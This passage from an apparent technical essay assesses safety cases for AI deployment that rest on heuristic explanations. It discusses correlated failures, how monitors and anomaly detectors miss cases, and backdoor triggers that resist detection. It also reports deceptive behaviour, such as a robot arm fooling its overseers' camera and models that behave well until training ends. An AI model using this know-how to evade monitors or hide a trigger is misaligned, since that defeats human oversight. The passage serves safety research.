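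0.99 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁸.

The original estimate was a billion times lower than the company's limit, but the corrected figure is ten times higher than the limit. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the second term, so the total would be almost exactly the same if the explanation's estimate had been 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁸. To get below one in a billion, the company needs either a lower fallback risk or slightly more than 99.9 per cent trust in the explanation.

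The 10⁻⁸ risks on different inputs are also correlated, because the company relies on the same explanation for every input. If they were independent, we would expect about ten catastrophes in a billion inputs, and at least one would be almost certain. But if the explanation is sound, the chance of any catastrophe in a billion inputs is about one in a billion. If it is wrong in the worst way, there will be about a thousand catastrophes unless somebody stops the deployment. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 1 per cent, which is the chance that the explanation is wrong. The constant term in Rushby's formula for aircraft works in the same way.

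A limit on the risk of the whole deployment would make this visible. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case in terms of such a limit and gives 0.1 per cent as an example. With 99 per cent trust, the company also exceeds that limit by a factor of ten.

The fallback risk of 10⁻⁶ covers only a failure of independence. If the inputs in deployment differ from the stated distribution, the three individual rates may be wrong as well. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its users will supply inputs on which the risk is one in ten thousand. This adds 10⁻⁶ to the total risk, a hundred times as much as the doubt about the explanation adds. The company should then work on the inputs before doing more work on the explanation.

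In the safety case, the company can claim only that if the explanation misses nothing that matters and the estimator is sound, the detector will mark about one output in 10¹⁸. Both conditions need their own evidence, and the main claim has to use the total risk.

### Where could 99 per cent trust come from?

Ord and colleagues start with how often experts make mistakes. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be 0.1 to 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so retraction rates give only a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. People also get simple arithmetic wrong. Hospital staff make errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and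 the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying.

Longer arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, which is over a million times the stated risk.

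By these standards, 99 per cent trust in a new kind of argument about a very large network is not especially cautious. Such base rates are useful because they include mistakes nobody has thought of, but retractions and drug charts may be a poor guide to heuristic explanations, which are most likely to fail because they omit something.

Ord and colleagues therefore split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and ask how much to trust each. For a heuristic explanation, we can treat the estimator's rules as the theory, the explanation as the model, and running the estimator as the calculation. The calculation is the easiest to trust, because other people can rerun the program. The explanation is the hardest, because a model can leave out something important even when experts understand the theory and know that the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo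 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the test irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

An omission can also go unnoticed for years. Part of the collider's safety argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument therefore does not imply a dangerous system, but the original figure was not a good reason for confidence.

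A track record would be better evidence than general error rates. The company could use the same method to explain many networks for which it can check the answer, and count how often the explanation leads to a badly wrong estimate. If about 300 independent trials produced no failures, it could claim at least 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To claim 99.9 per cent, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaas and Habli's standard calls for evidence of this kind.

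Unfortunately, the answer is easiest to check when the network is small or the behaviour is common. The company needs the method to work on a large network for an event too rare to sample, and success on the easy cases may not carry over. Ord and colleagues recommend testing an estimate on smaller and more common disasters, which would help somewhat. For instance, the company could use the explanation to predict how often the model deletes a single file by mistake, then compare the prediction with samples.

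A second, independent argument can reduce how much trust the first one needs. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. It gives three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first is that any such black hole would decay quickly. If that is wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays should then already have produced harmful ones on Earth. If that is wrong too, calculations about dense stars suggest that the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will otherwise last.

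The company could similarly add a monitor that stops harmful code before it runs. Suppose the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of not working and otherwise stops every catastrophe. If its failure is independent of whether the explanation is wrong, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit. But this calculation again relies on the presumption of independence. If the monitor uses the same detector as the estimate, the same disguised output could make both fail.

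Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk only because the original estimate is so low that almost any other would be higher. This is their reply to the objection that it is unfair for doubt always to have this effect. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. In their example of the report, someone who is 90 per cent sure that it is flawed should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

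A better objection is that the trust values are mostly guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are unlikely, but argue that crude ones are enough to show when an estimate is too good to be true. They are right about rejecting 10⁻¹⁸, but approving the deployment is harder because it depends on whether the explanation deserves 99 or 99.9 per cent trust, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell the two apart.

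### Explanatory evidence in existing frameworks

Published frameworks leave room for explanations of a network, though mostly for a weaker kind than the company needs. Clymer and colleagues divide safety arguments into four categories:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
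- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The company's explanation fits best under trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues name two reasons why good behaviour in tests might not continue in deployment. One is distribution shift, where deployment differs from the tests, for example because users try harder than the testers did to find harmful inputs. The other is what they call black swans, inputs rare enough to be absent from the tests but common enough to turn up in deployment. A heuristic explanation is aimed at black swans, since it could estimate the rate of an event that no test has produced. It does not solve distribution shift, because the estimate is for one stated distribution.

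Clymer and colleagues include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, among their examples of both control and trustworthiness arguments. They list formal certification separately, under trustworthiness. They rate each example on how practical it is, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for much more powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

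Anthropic gives a more detailed example in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. The sketches concern models so capable that developers can't rule out the models sabotaging safety tests. One sketch relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many "features", some of which seem to correspond to concepts such as deception. Developers choose the most concerning features and end a session if any of them becomes active. To check that this works, they deliberately train some models to misbehave. The features should be active whenever those models misbehave, and switching the features off should prevent the misbehaviour. One team also builds models with hidden faults for another team to find. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical.

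Anthropic does not claim that the features correctly describe how the model computes its outputs, and thinks this would be hard to demonstrate. The features work as an alarm, and the reason to trust it is that it went off when it should have in tests. An alarm can be useful without an accurate account of the mechanism, but the company's estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is worthless if the explanation misdescribes the structure.

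Both approaches can fail because something is missing. To address this, Anthropic proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to give a model a hidden trigger, then looking for features in enough of the training data to find anything that appears that often. It warns that this might require an impractical amount of data or number of features. It believes that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

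*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit place for a heuristic explanation. Its seven families of evidence include a mechanistic one, separate from formal methods and from empirical evidence, and one of its five types of argument is "causal/explanatory". Another type is risk-based. The categories can overlap, and the company's case would belong to both. It is less clear which of the paper's kinds of reasoning (deductive, inductive, abductive, statistical or analogical) the company would be using. A heuristic estimate is mostly a deduction from the weights, but it also depends on the presumption of independence, and a reviewer who filed it under deduction could easily overlook that. Lee and colleagues doubt how much mechanistic evidence is available, writing that people can't interpret the internal mechanisms of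 large networks in causal or mechanistic terms.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases, but these rely mainly on evidence other than heuristic explanations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company uses several layers of protection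 so that it depends less on any one of them. A heuristic explanation could be one more layer in such a case, where an error in it would do less damage than in a case that relied on the explanation alone.

No published safety case appears to rest on a heuristic explanation. Complete cases of any kind about misaligned models are very new. When Anthropic prepared a pilot, it wrote that it had published sketches of possible arguments but had never produced a complete case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the result, a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and information from hundreds of people. The report covers nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control was inadequate for today's models.

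## How much can a hidden correlation change, and how would it be caught?

The company's explanation treated three conditions as unrelated: the output deletes a customer's data, deletes the backups, and switches off the alarm. The company therefore multiplied their rates, each one in a million. Suppose that on one input in a hundred million (a probability of 10⁻⁸), a phrase in the customer's instructions makes the model treat a working server as one due for disposal, and the model does all three.

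Each condition's own rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸, an increase of 1 per cent. The probability that all three hold is

10⁻⁸ + (1 − 10⁻⁸) × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁸,

because the shared cause is enough by itself. The original estimate was too low by a factor of ten billion.

| | No shared cause | Shared cause of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each condition | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that all three hold | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
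| Catastrophes at a billion inputs a day | One in a billion days | Ten a day |

The shared cause is an undercutting defeater, as parity was for pairs of consecutive primes. The worst case in the earlier calculation, 10⁻⁶, required the three conditions always to occur together. Here the other two conditions accompany only about one deletion in a hundred, but the risk is still ten times the company's limit.

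The company could detect almost none of this from the individual rates. To measure a rate of one in a million to within 1 per cent, it would need about 10,000 hits, and therefore about ten billion samples. Even then it would not know what the rate would have been without the shared cause. If the company checked all three conditions on each of the three million samples behind the original estimate, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the catastrophe, in which all three hold together. It would have no chance if it checked only one condition on each sample, which is all the estimate requires.

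### Common causes in engineering

Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. For example, two pumps are a poor safeguard against flooding if the same power cut can stop both.

The best-known test of the problem in software concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

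*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently fail independently. It used 27 versions of one program, written separately by programmers at two universities. Each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level.

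Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion covered only the problem the programmers had worked on, and versions that fail together more often than predicted may still be safer than a single version. But the result shows that separate authorship does not guarantee independence.

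Butler and Finelli make a more general criticism in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that for software that must fail only extremely rarely, experiments cannot justify the independence assumption, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The company has the same difficulty. It assumed independence to avoid measuring a very rare joint event, but confirming the assumption directly would mean measuring that event.

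### Do language models fail together?

Cost was once a major obstacle to N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Whether the models' mistakes are independent also matters for the company's safeguards. ARC suggests building a catastrophe detector out of language models that investigate an output together, but such a detector might have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

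*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In another dataset, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

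Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. For a catastrophe detector, the corresponding mistake would be to pass a harmful output.

Later results suggest that adding more models helps less than one would hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

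It may be possible to choose models that fail together less often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studies 38 models. For each pair, it measures how much more a program can compress their answers to open-ended prompts together than separately, which shows how much the texts have in common. It corrects this measure for how often each character appears, then compares it with the pair's shared mistakes on ten other benchmarks. The score for shared mistakes is zero if the models agree on wrong answers only as often as chance predicts. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict. When the pairs were sorted instead by how much their answers differed in meaning, the averages at the two ends were almost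 the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

All of these tests use exam questions, many of which have a tempting wrong answer, so the results are indirect evidence about how often a model and its monitor would both fail on a catastrophic output. But they are a good reason not to assume that two models fail independently merely because different companies built them. The parts of a single network have even more in common, since one training process shaped them all.

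### Looking for the correlation before deployment

The company's first option is to look at inputs on which one condition already holds, such as those on which the model deletes the data. If the two conditions were independent, the model would also delete the backups on about one in a million of these inputs. With the shared cause, it does so on about one in a hundred. If the company collected 300 such inputs, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one on which the model did both, and finding one would almost certainly reveal the shared cause.

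These inputs are hard to collect. At a rate of one in a million, finding 300 of them takes about 300 million samples, and a sample that large already has a 95 per cent chance of containing the full catastrophe. The company would save some work by checking the second and third conditions only when the first holds, but it would still have to run the model just as many times. To rule out a shared cause as rare as the company's limit, one in a billion, it would need about 3,000 such inputs and three billion samples.

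The method saves more if the company can produce deletions easily, for example by slightly changing inputs known to cause them. But the shared cause accounts for only 1 per cent of deletions. If the company starts from an ordinary deletion, its variations may all be ordinary too, and it could examine thousands without finding the phrase that makes the model dispose of the server.

### Tracking covariances

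A second option is to record the correlations in the explanation. The covariance between any two conditions is about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01. In many settings people would ignore a correlation that small.

Suppose the explanation lists all three covariances exactly, and the estimator uses cumulant propagation, which sets unlisted terms to zero. To the original 10⁻¹⁸ it adds, for each pair, the covariance times the rate of the remaining condition:

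10⁻¹⁸ + 3 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

This estimate is 30,000 times higher than before but still more than 300,000 times too low. Nearly all of the true probability comes from the third-order term, which measures how much more often the three conditions occur together than the pairs predict.

An auditor can check every pair of variables and still miss a dependence among them. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, there are three facts to record: the result of the first coin, the result of the second, and whether they match. Each pair of facts is independent, but any two determine the third.

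Listing every term soon becomes impractical. A layer with 1,000 values has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and a shared cause could link values in different layers. Keeping only the low-order terms could leave out the largest ones, which ARC warns are of higher order for some weights. Naming the shared cause would take far less work, but someone must first know that it exists. If the explanation includes the fact that one input in a hundred million triggers all three conditions, the estimator gets 10⁻⁸ immediately, just as it got the three-input circuit right once the explanation included what happened when S was 1.

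### Comparing estimates with what happens

Comparing the estimator's predictions with observed frequencies can reveal that a cause is missing without identifying it. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most 0.005, so the gap is about two standard errors and starts to become distinguishable from sampling noise.

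ARC describes two ways this gap could arise. Different gates may use the same inputs, in which case the explanation should include the correlation. Or the circuit may depend on only the first ten bits, and happen to output 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 ways to set them. The explanation should then specify which bits matter, so that the estimator can check all 1,024 settings. There is no deeper reason for the 49 per cent, which would be an unsurprising share of heads in 1,024 coin tosses.

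This check works well for common behaviour. However, a million samples will almost certainly contain no instance of the company's catastrophe whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁸ per sample, so the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence for the explanation. If one does appear, it is strong evidence against the explanation, because at 10⁻¹⁸ the chance of seeing any in a million samples is only one in a trillion.

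ARC's target for an estimator has the same limitation if the company relies on it alone. An estimator meets the target if its squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same computing time. With three million samples, the expected squared error of sampling an event of probability 10⁻⁸ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that returned 10⁻¹⁸ would have a squared error of only about 10⁻¹⁶, so it would meet the target despite missing the cause entirely. The target rules out this mistake only when the budget exceeds about a hundred million samples. ARC expects estimators to do much better than the target on networks with a lot of structure, and the company would need that to be true here.

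### Searching for inputs that fail

The company can search for inputs that cause a catastrophe instead of waiting for one to happen by chance. In the training scheme that ARC starts from, one process adjusts the input distribution so that the detector marks as many outputs as possible, while another adjusts the model so that the detector marks as few as possible. A search like this could find the disposal phrase quickly if partial successes lead towards it, for example if similar phrases make the model delete the data but not the backups.

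A search can miss a cause that gives no such clues, like a trigger that works only when every character is right. An unsuccessful search therefore supports the explanation only to the extent that the same search method has found comparable faults in other models, including ones hidden on purpose.

Finding an input that causes a catastrophe shows that the model can fail, which is important if attackers will look for such inputs, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. If the model accepts 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, all equally likely, a correct estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability of catastrophe still implies that about a trillion of them cause one. The company would have to work out why the model fails on the input it found and how often the same reason applies. The explanation is wrong if the reason is a phrase that appears in one input in a hundred million, but it may be right if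 the reason is peculiar to that input.

### Building the explanation during training

Every method so far looks for the correlation in a finished network. ARC would prefer to build the explanation alongside training. If one training step made the same internal signal control the deletion of both data and backups, a program tracking training could record the connection when it first appeared.

ARC hopes this program would need about as much computing time as the training itself, which would roughly double the total. It says the extra computing would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

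This approach could detect correlations that are very hard to recognize afterwards, but it depends on a complete record of training. A company that buys a trained network and adjusts it for its customers sees only the last part of that process. ARC's proposed guarantee is also an average over the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a method could satisfy it and still give a bad estimate for the network that the company deploys.

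### Mechanistic anomaly detection

If nobody finds the shared cause in advance, a monitor might still detect it while the model is running. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do this by flagging an input when the explanation does not cover how the model produced its output.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, uses a robot arm as an introductory example. Its developers wanted the arm to grasp a ball and rewarded it when a camera showed the ball in its grasp. The arm learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The two behaviours look alike on camera, but Neyman expects a system that deceives its overseers to have different internal activity from one that does the task.

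A simple way to detect the difference is to compare the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on inputs where it behaved well, and flag anything unusual. Neyman objects that this comparison treats every direction of variation as equally important, though some influence the output much more than others. Neyman's second objection is that it may miss an anomaly that appears only in a combination of values, such as the product of three activations, when each of the three looks normal by itself.

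ARC proposes starting with an explanation of why the model does well on the trusted inputs. The explanation identifies the features that produce the good performance, which may include products of several activations. When a new input also earns a high reward, a program predicts the reward using only those features. If they account for the reward, the model is succeeding for the usual reasons. Otherwise, the program flags the input.

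For the company, the explanation would cover the ordinary ways the model deletes data or switches off an alarm. An output that did both through a shared signal would not fit that explanation, so the monitor could stop it before it ran, even if nobody had imagined the disposal phrase.

The proposal assumes that the model behaves as intended on every trusted input. In a set of a billion trusted inputs, however, the shared cause would have acted on about ten. If nobody noticed those ten, the explanation might include the shared cause as a normal mechanism, and the monitor would then not flag inputs on which it acts.

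False alarms are another practical problem. At a billion inputs a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one input in a thousand would raise a million false alarms, along with alarms for ten real catastrophes. The company could block every flagged output automatically, but people could not investigate them all.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors that look for statistical outliers inside a model. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names they had not seen.

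Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rate a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best average was 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. These detectors could also use the test cases, without labels, before scoring them. Detectors without that help did somewhat worse, though they are closer to what the company needs to stop a catastrophe the first time. No detector worked well for both models on all tasks, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

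A detector can also appear to work for the wrong reason. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognizing that a name was new. When the researchers used 16 names of each kind, most of the tasks they compared became harder. Tasks that were easy for one detector also tended to be easy for the others. Running several detectors may therefore add less protection than expected, since they are likely to miss the same cases.

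These detectors' results show that the simple alternative is unreliable even when researchers create the anomaly themselves and know what it looks like. The results do not count directly against ARC's proposal, because the detectors did not use heuristic explanations.

### Does every correlation have a reason?

None of these methods would work if a network could have large correlations for no reason that anyone could state. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes this does not happen. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if the explanation fell short of a proof.

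ARC makes the idea precise with reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit on 3n bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do produce none, but they have a structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ones.

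ARC conjectures that a single fast checking program can recognize all such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short explanation would make the checker accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no explanation would. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. At 99 per cent, the checker can accept some circuits that only might have the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property, so the checker has to accept that structure as an explanation even though some circuits with it lack the property.

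Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. The informal notes *refuting NCP* take the view that the principle should hold for many roughly compressible systems, but not in general. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs, and to change its research direction.

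The principle covers cases like the company's shared cause. If a network with a vast number of possible inputs fails on one in a hundred million of them when its known structure predicts one in 10¹⁸, chance is not a plausible explanation, and there should be another one. But the conjecture implies only that a short explanation exists, and the company still has to find it.

### Could the reason be impossible to find?

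Research on backdoors gives some idea of how hard this could be. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1 on each input.
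2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a second function, f*, which differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random for the defender to have a chance. Otherwise, the attacker could choose two equally natural functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original.

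With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. To win, the defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably includes no input on which f and f* differ. The new function should then behave like f. The defender repeats this several times, and if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the given input, that input is probably the trigger.

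*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that d is similar to the number of parameters in a neural network. For a network with a billion parameters, a cause that acts on one input in a hundred million is too common for the theorem to guarantee detection. ARC says training should remove a cause this common. If there are about as many training examples as parameters, the cause would act on around ten of them. This works only if whoever scores those examples recognizes the outputs as bad.

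The game is only an analogy for faults that arise in training. ARC is most worried about a model that behaves well until it detects that training is over, and the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. If ordinary training produced the fault, new models trained to vote on the answer might have it too. Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for defences that examine how the model computes its answer on the given input.

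Decision trees are one example where a defense works. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches an answer. A random input has about a one in a billion chance of reaching any particular answer that is 30 questions deep. If the tree has 1,000 possible answers, the chance of reaching any answer at least that deep is less than one in a million. A backdoor that changes very few outputs has to involve a deep branch, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many.

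A similar check for logical formulas, which looks for unusual inputs at each gate, can fail. Christiano and colleagues describe two formulas that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger. When inputs are random, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate's inputs look unusual when the trigger arrives. The anomaly is in how the gates' values combine. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active on random inputs but is active on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues offer rewriting formulas before checking them only as a possible defence. An explanation that describes each part of a network accurately could miss a shared cause in the same way.

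Cryptographic results show that, in the worst case, no efficient method can detect every backdoor, even if the method examines a particular input as well as the model.

ARC replies that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as these worst cases. It admits that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, and most networks are already hard for people to understand. Its main hope is again the training record. In ARC's worst-case construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret information could easily recognize the trigger. Similarly, someone who can see the whole training process may be able to find a correlation that nobody could find from the finished weights. ARC has not shown that this works for real networks.

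## How far can such explanations be produced for neural networks today?

Nobody can yet produce a heuristic explanation of a large trained network, so the company could not finish its safety case even if it had solved every other problem. Researchers have results for much simpler cases, mostly untrained networks with random weights.

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton worked on a small version of the company's problem, which they call low probability estimation. They tried to estimate how often a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, produces one particular rare output on inputs from a stated distribution. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that tend to produce the output, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. If inputs with a certain word make up 1 per cent of the distribution but half of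 the samples, each rare output they produce counts as one fiftieth of an occurrence. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to values inside the network on ordinary inputs and uses its tail to estimate the chance of the rare output.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling performed better. This was a poor result for ARC, because activation extrapolation is much closer to a heuristic explanation. The result doesn't help the company much either, because importance sampling relies on the kind of search that can miss a trigger like the disposal phrase.

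### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since adopted a more exact standard for its methods. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that a heuristic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. ARC builds it up from a simpler version. Let M be an architecture, meaning a general design for a network, let θ be the weights of one network of that design, and let x be a random input. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, with these properties at every tolerance ε above zero:

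- The explanation is at most a constant number of times longer than the list of weights.
- G takes at most a constant number of times longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The estimate satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance.
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs. If ε = 0.001, G has to be at least as accurate as the average of a million samples, in about the time it would take to compute that average.

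ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a circuit takes n bits, a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the circuit outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that G checks. A sampler would return 1, but G should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n, unless the explanation gives a reason for the circuit to output 1 elsewhere.

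That seems perverse, and the sampler is very probably right. ARC defends the rule by pointing out that training may have shaped a model to look good on the inputs its developers check. The rule also applies to the model's parts, so if two internal signals rise and fall together on a hundred samples, G is not allowed to assume that they do so in general.

### Contexts, and explanations that someone can find

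The version above has a loophole. The explanation could contain the average output as a single number, and G could copy it. This would meet every condition, except perhaps the undefined last one, without explaining anything.

To close the loophole, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. G now has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen context, and the inequality becomes

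E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

In the company's case, c might be a customer's instructions and x the contents of the server. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average. An explanation about as long as the weights can't list that many averages, so one that works for most contexts must describe something the averages have in common.

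The new guarantee is an average over contexts, so G could do well on nearly all of them and badly on the few in which the model destroys data. ARC thinks a specific question may need its own extra explanation, roughly as long as the question.

Even this version claims only that a good explanation exists. The "train and explain" version adds the claim that a program can find it. For every training program T, there must be an explaining program E that receives the same random choices as T, takes longer by at most a constant factor, and outputs the explanation. This is the parallel record of training discussed above. The original version is the special case in which both programs have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful explanation.

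ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose the earlier circuit's output depends on only ten input bits, and G has time to check 512 of their 1,024 settings. If G assumes that half of the remaining outputs are ones, its expected squared error is about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. This fourfold improvement is modest, and the principle does not guarantee the larger gains that the company would need on a trained network.

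### Passing statistics through a random network

In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several problems with random data, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a long list of random constraints. The most detailed published result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies a type of neural network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer of an MLP computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

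The weights are independent random numbers, and the inputs come from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights. These networks are untrained, so the explanation can be empty.

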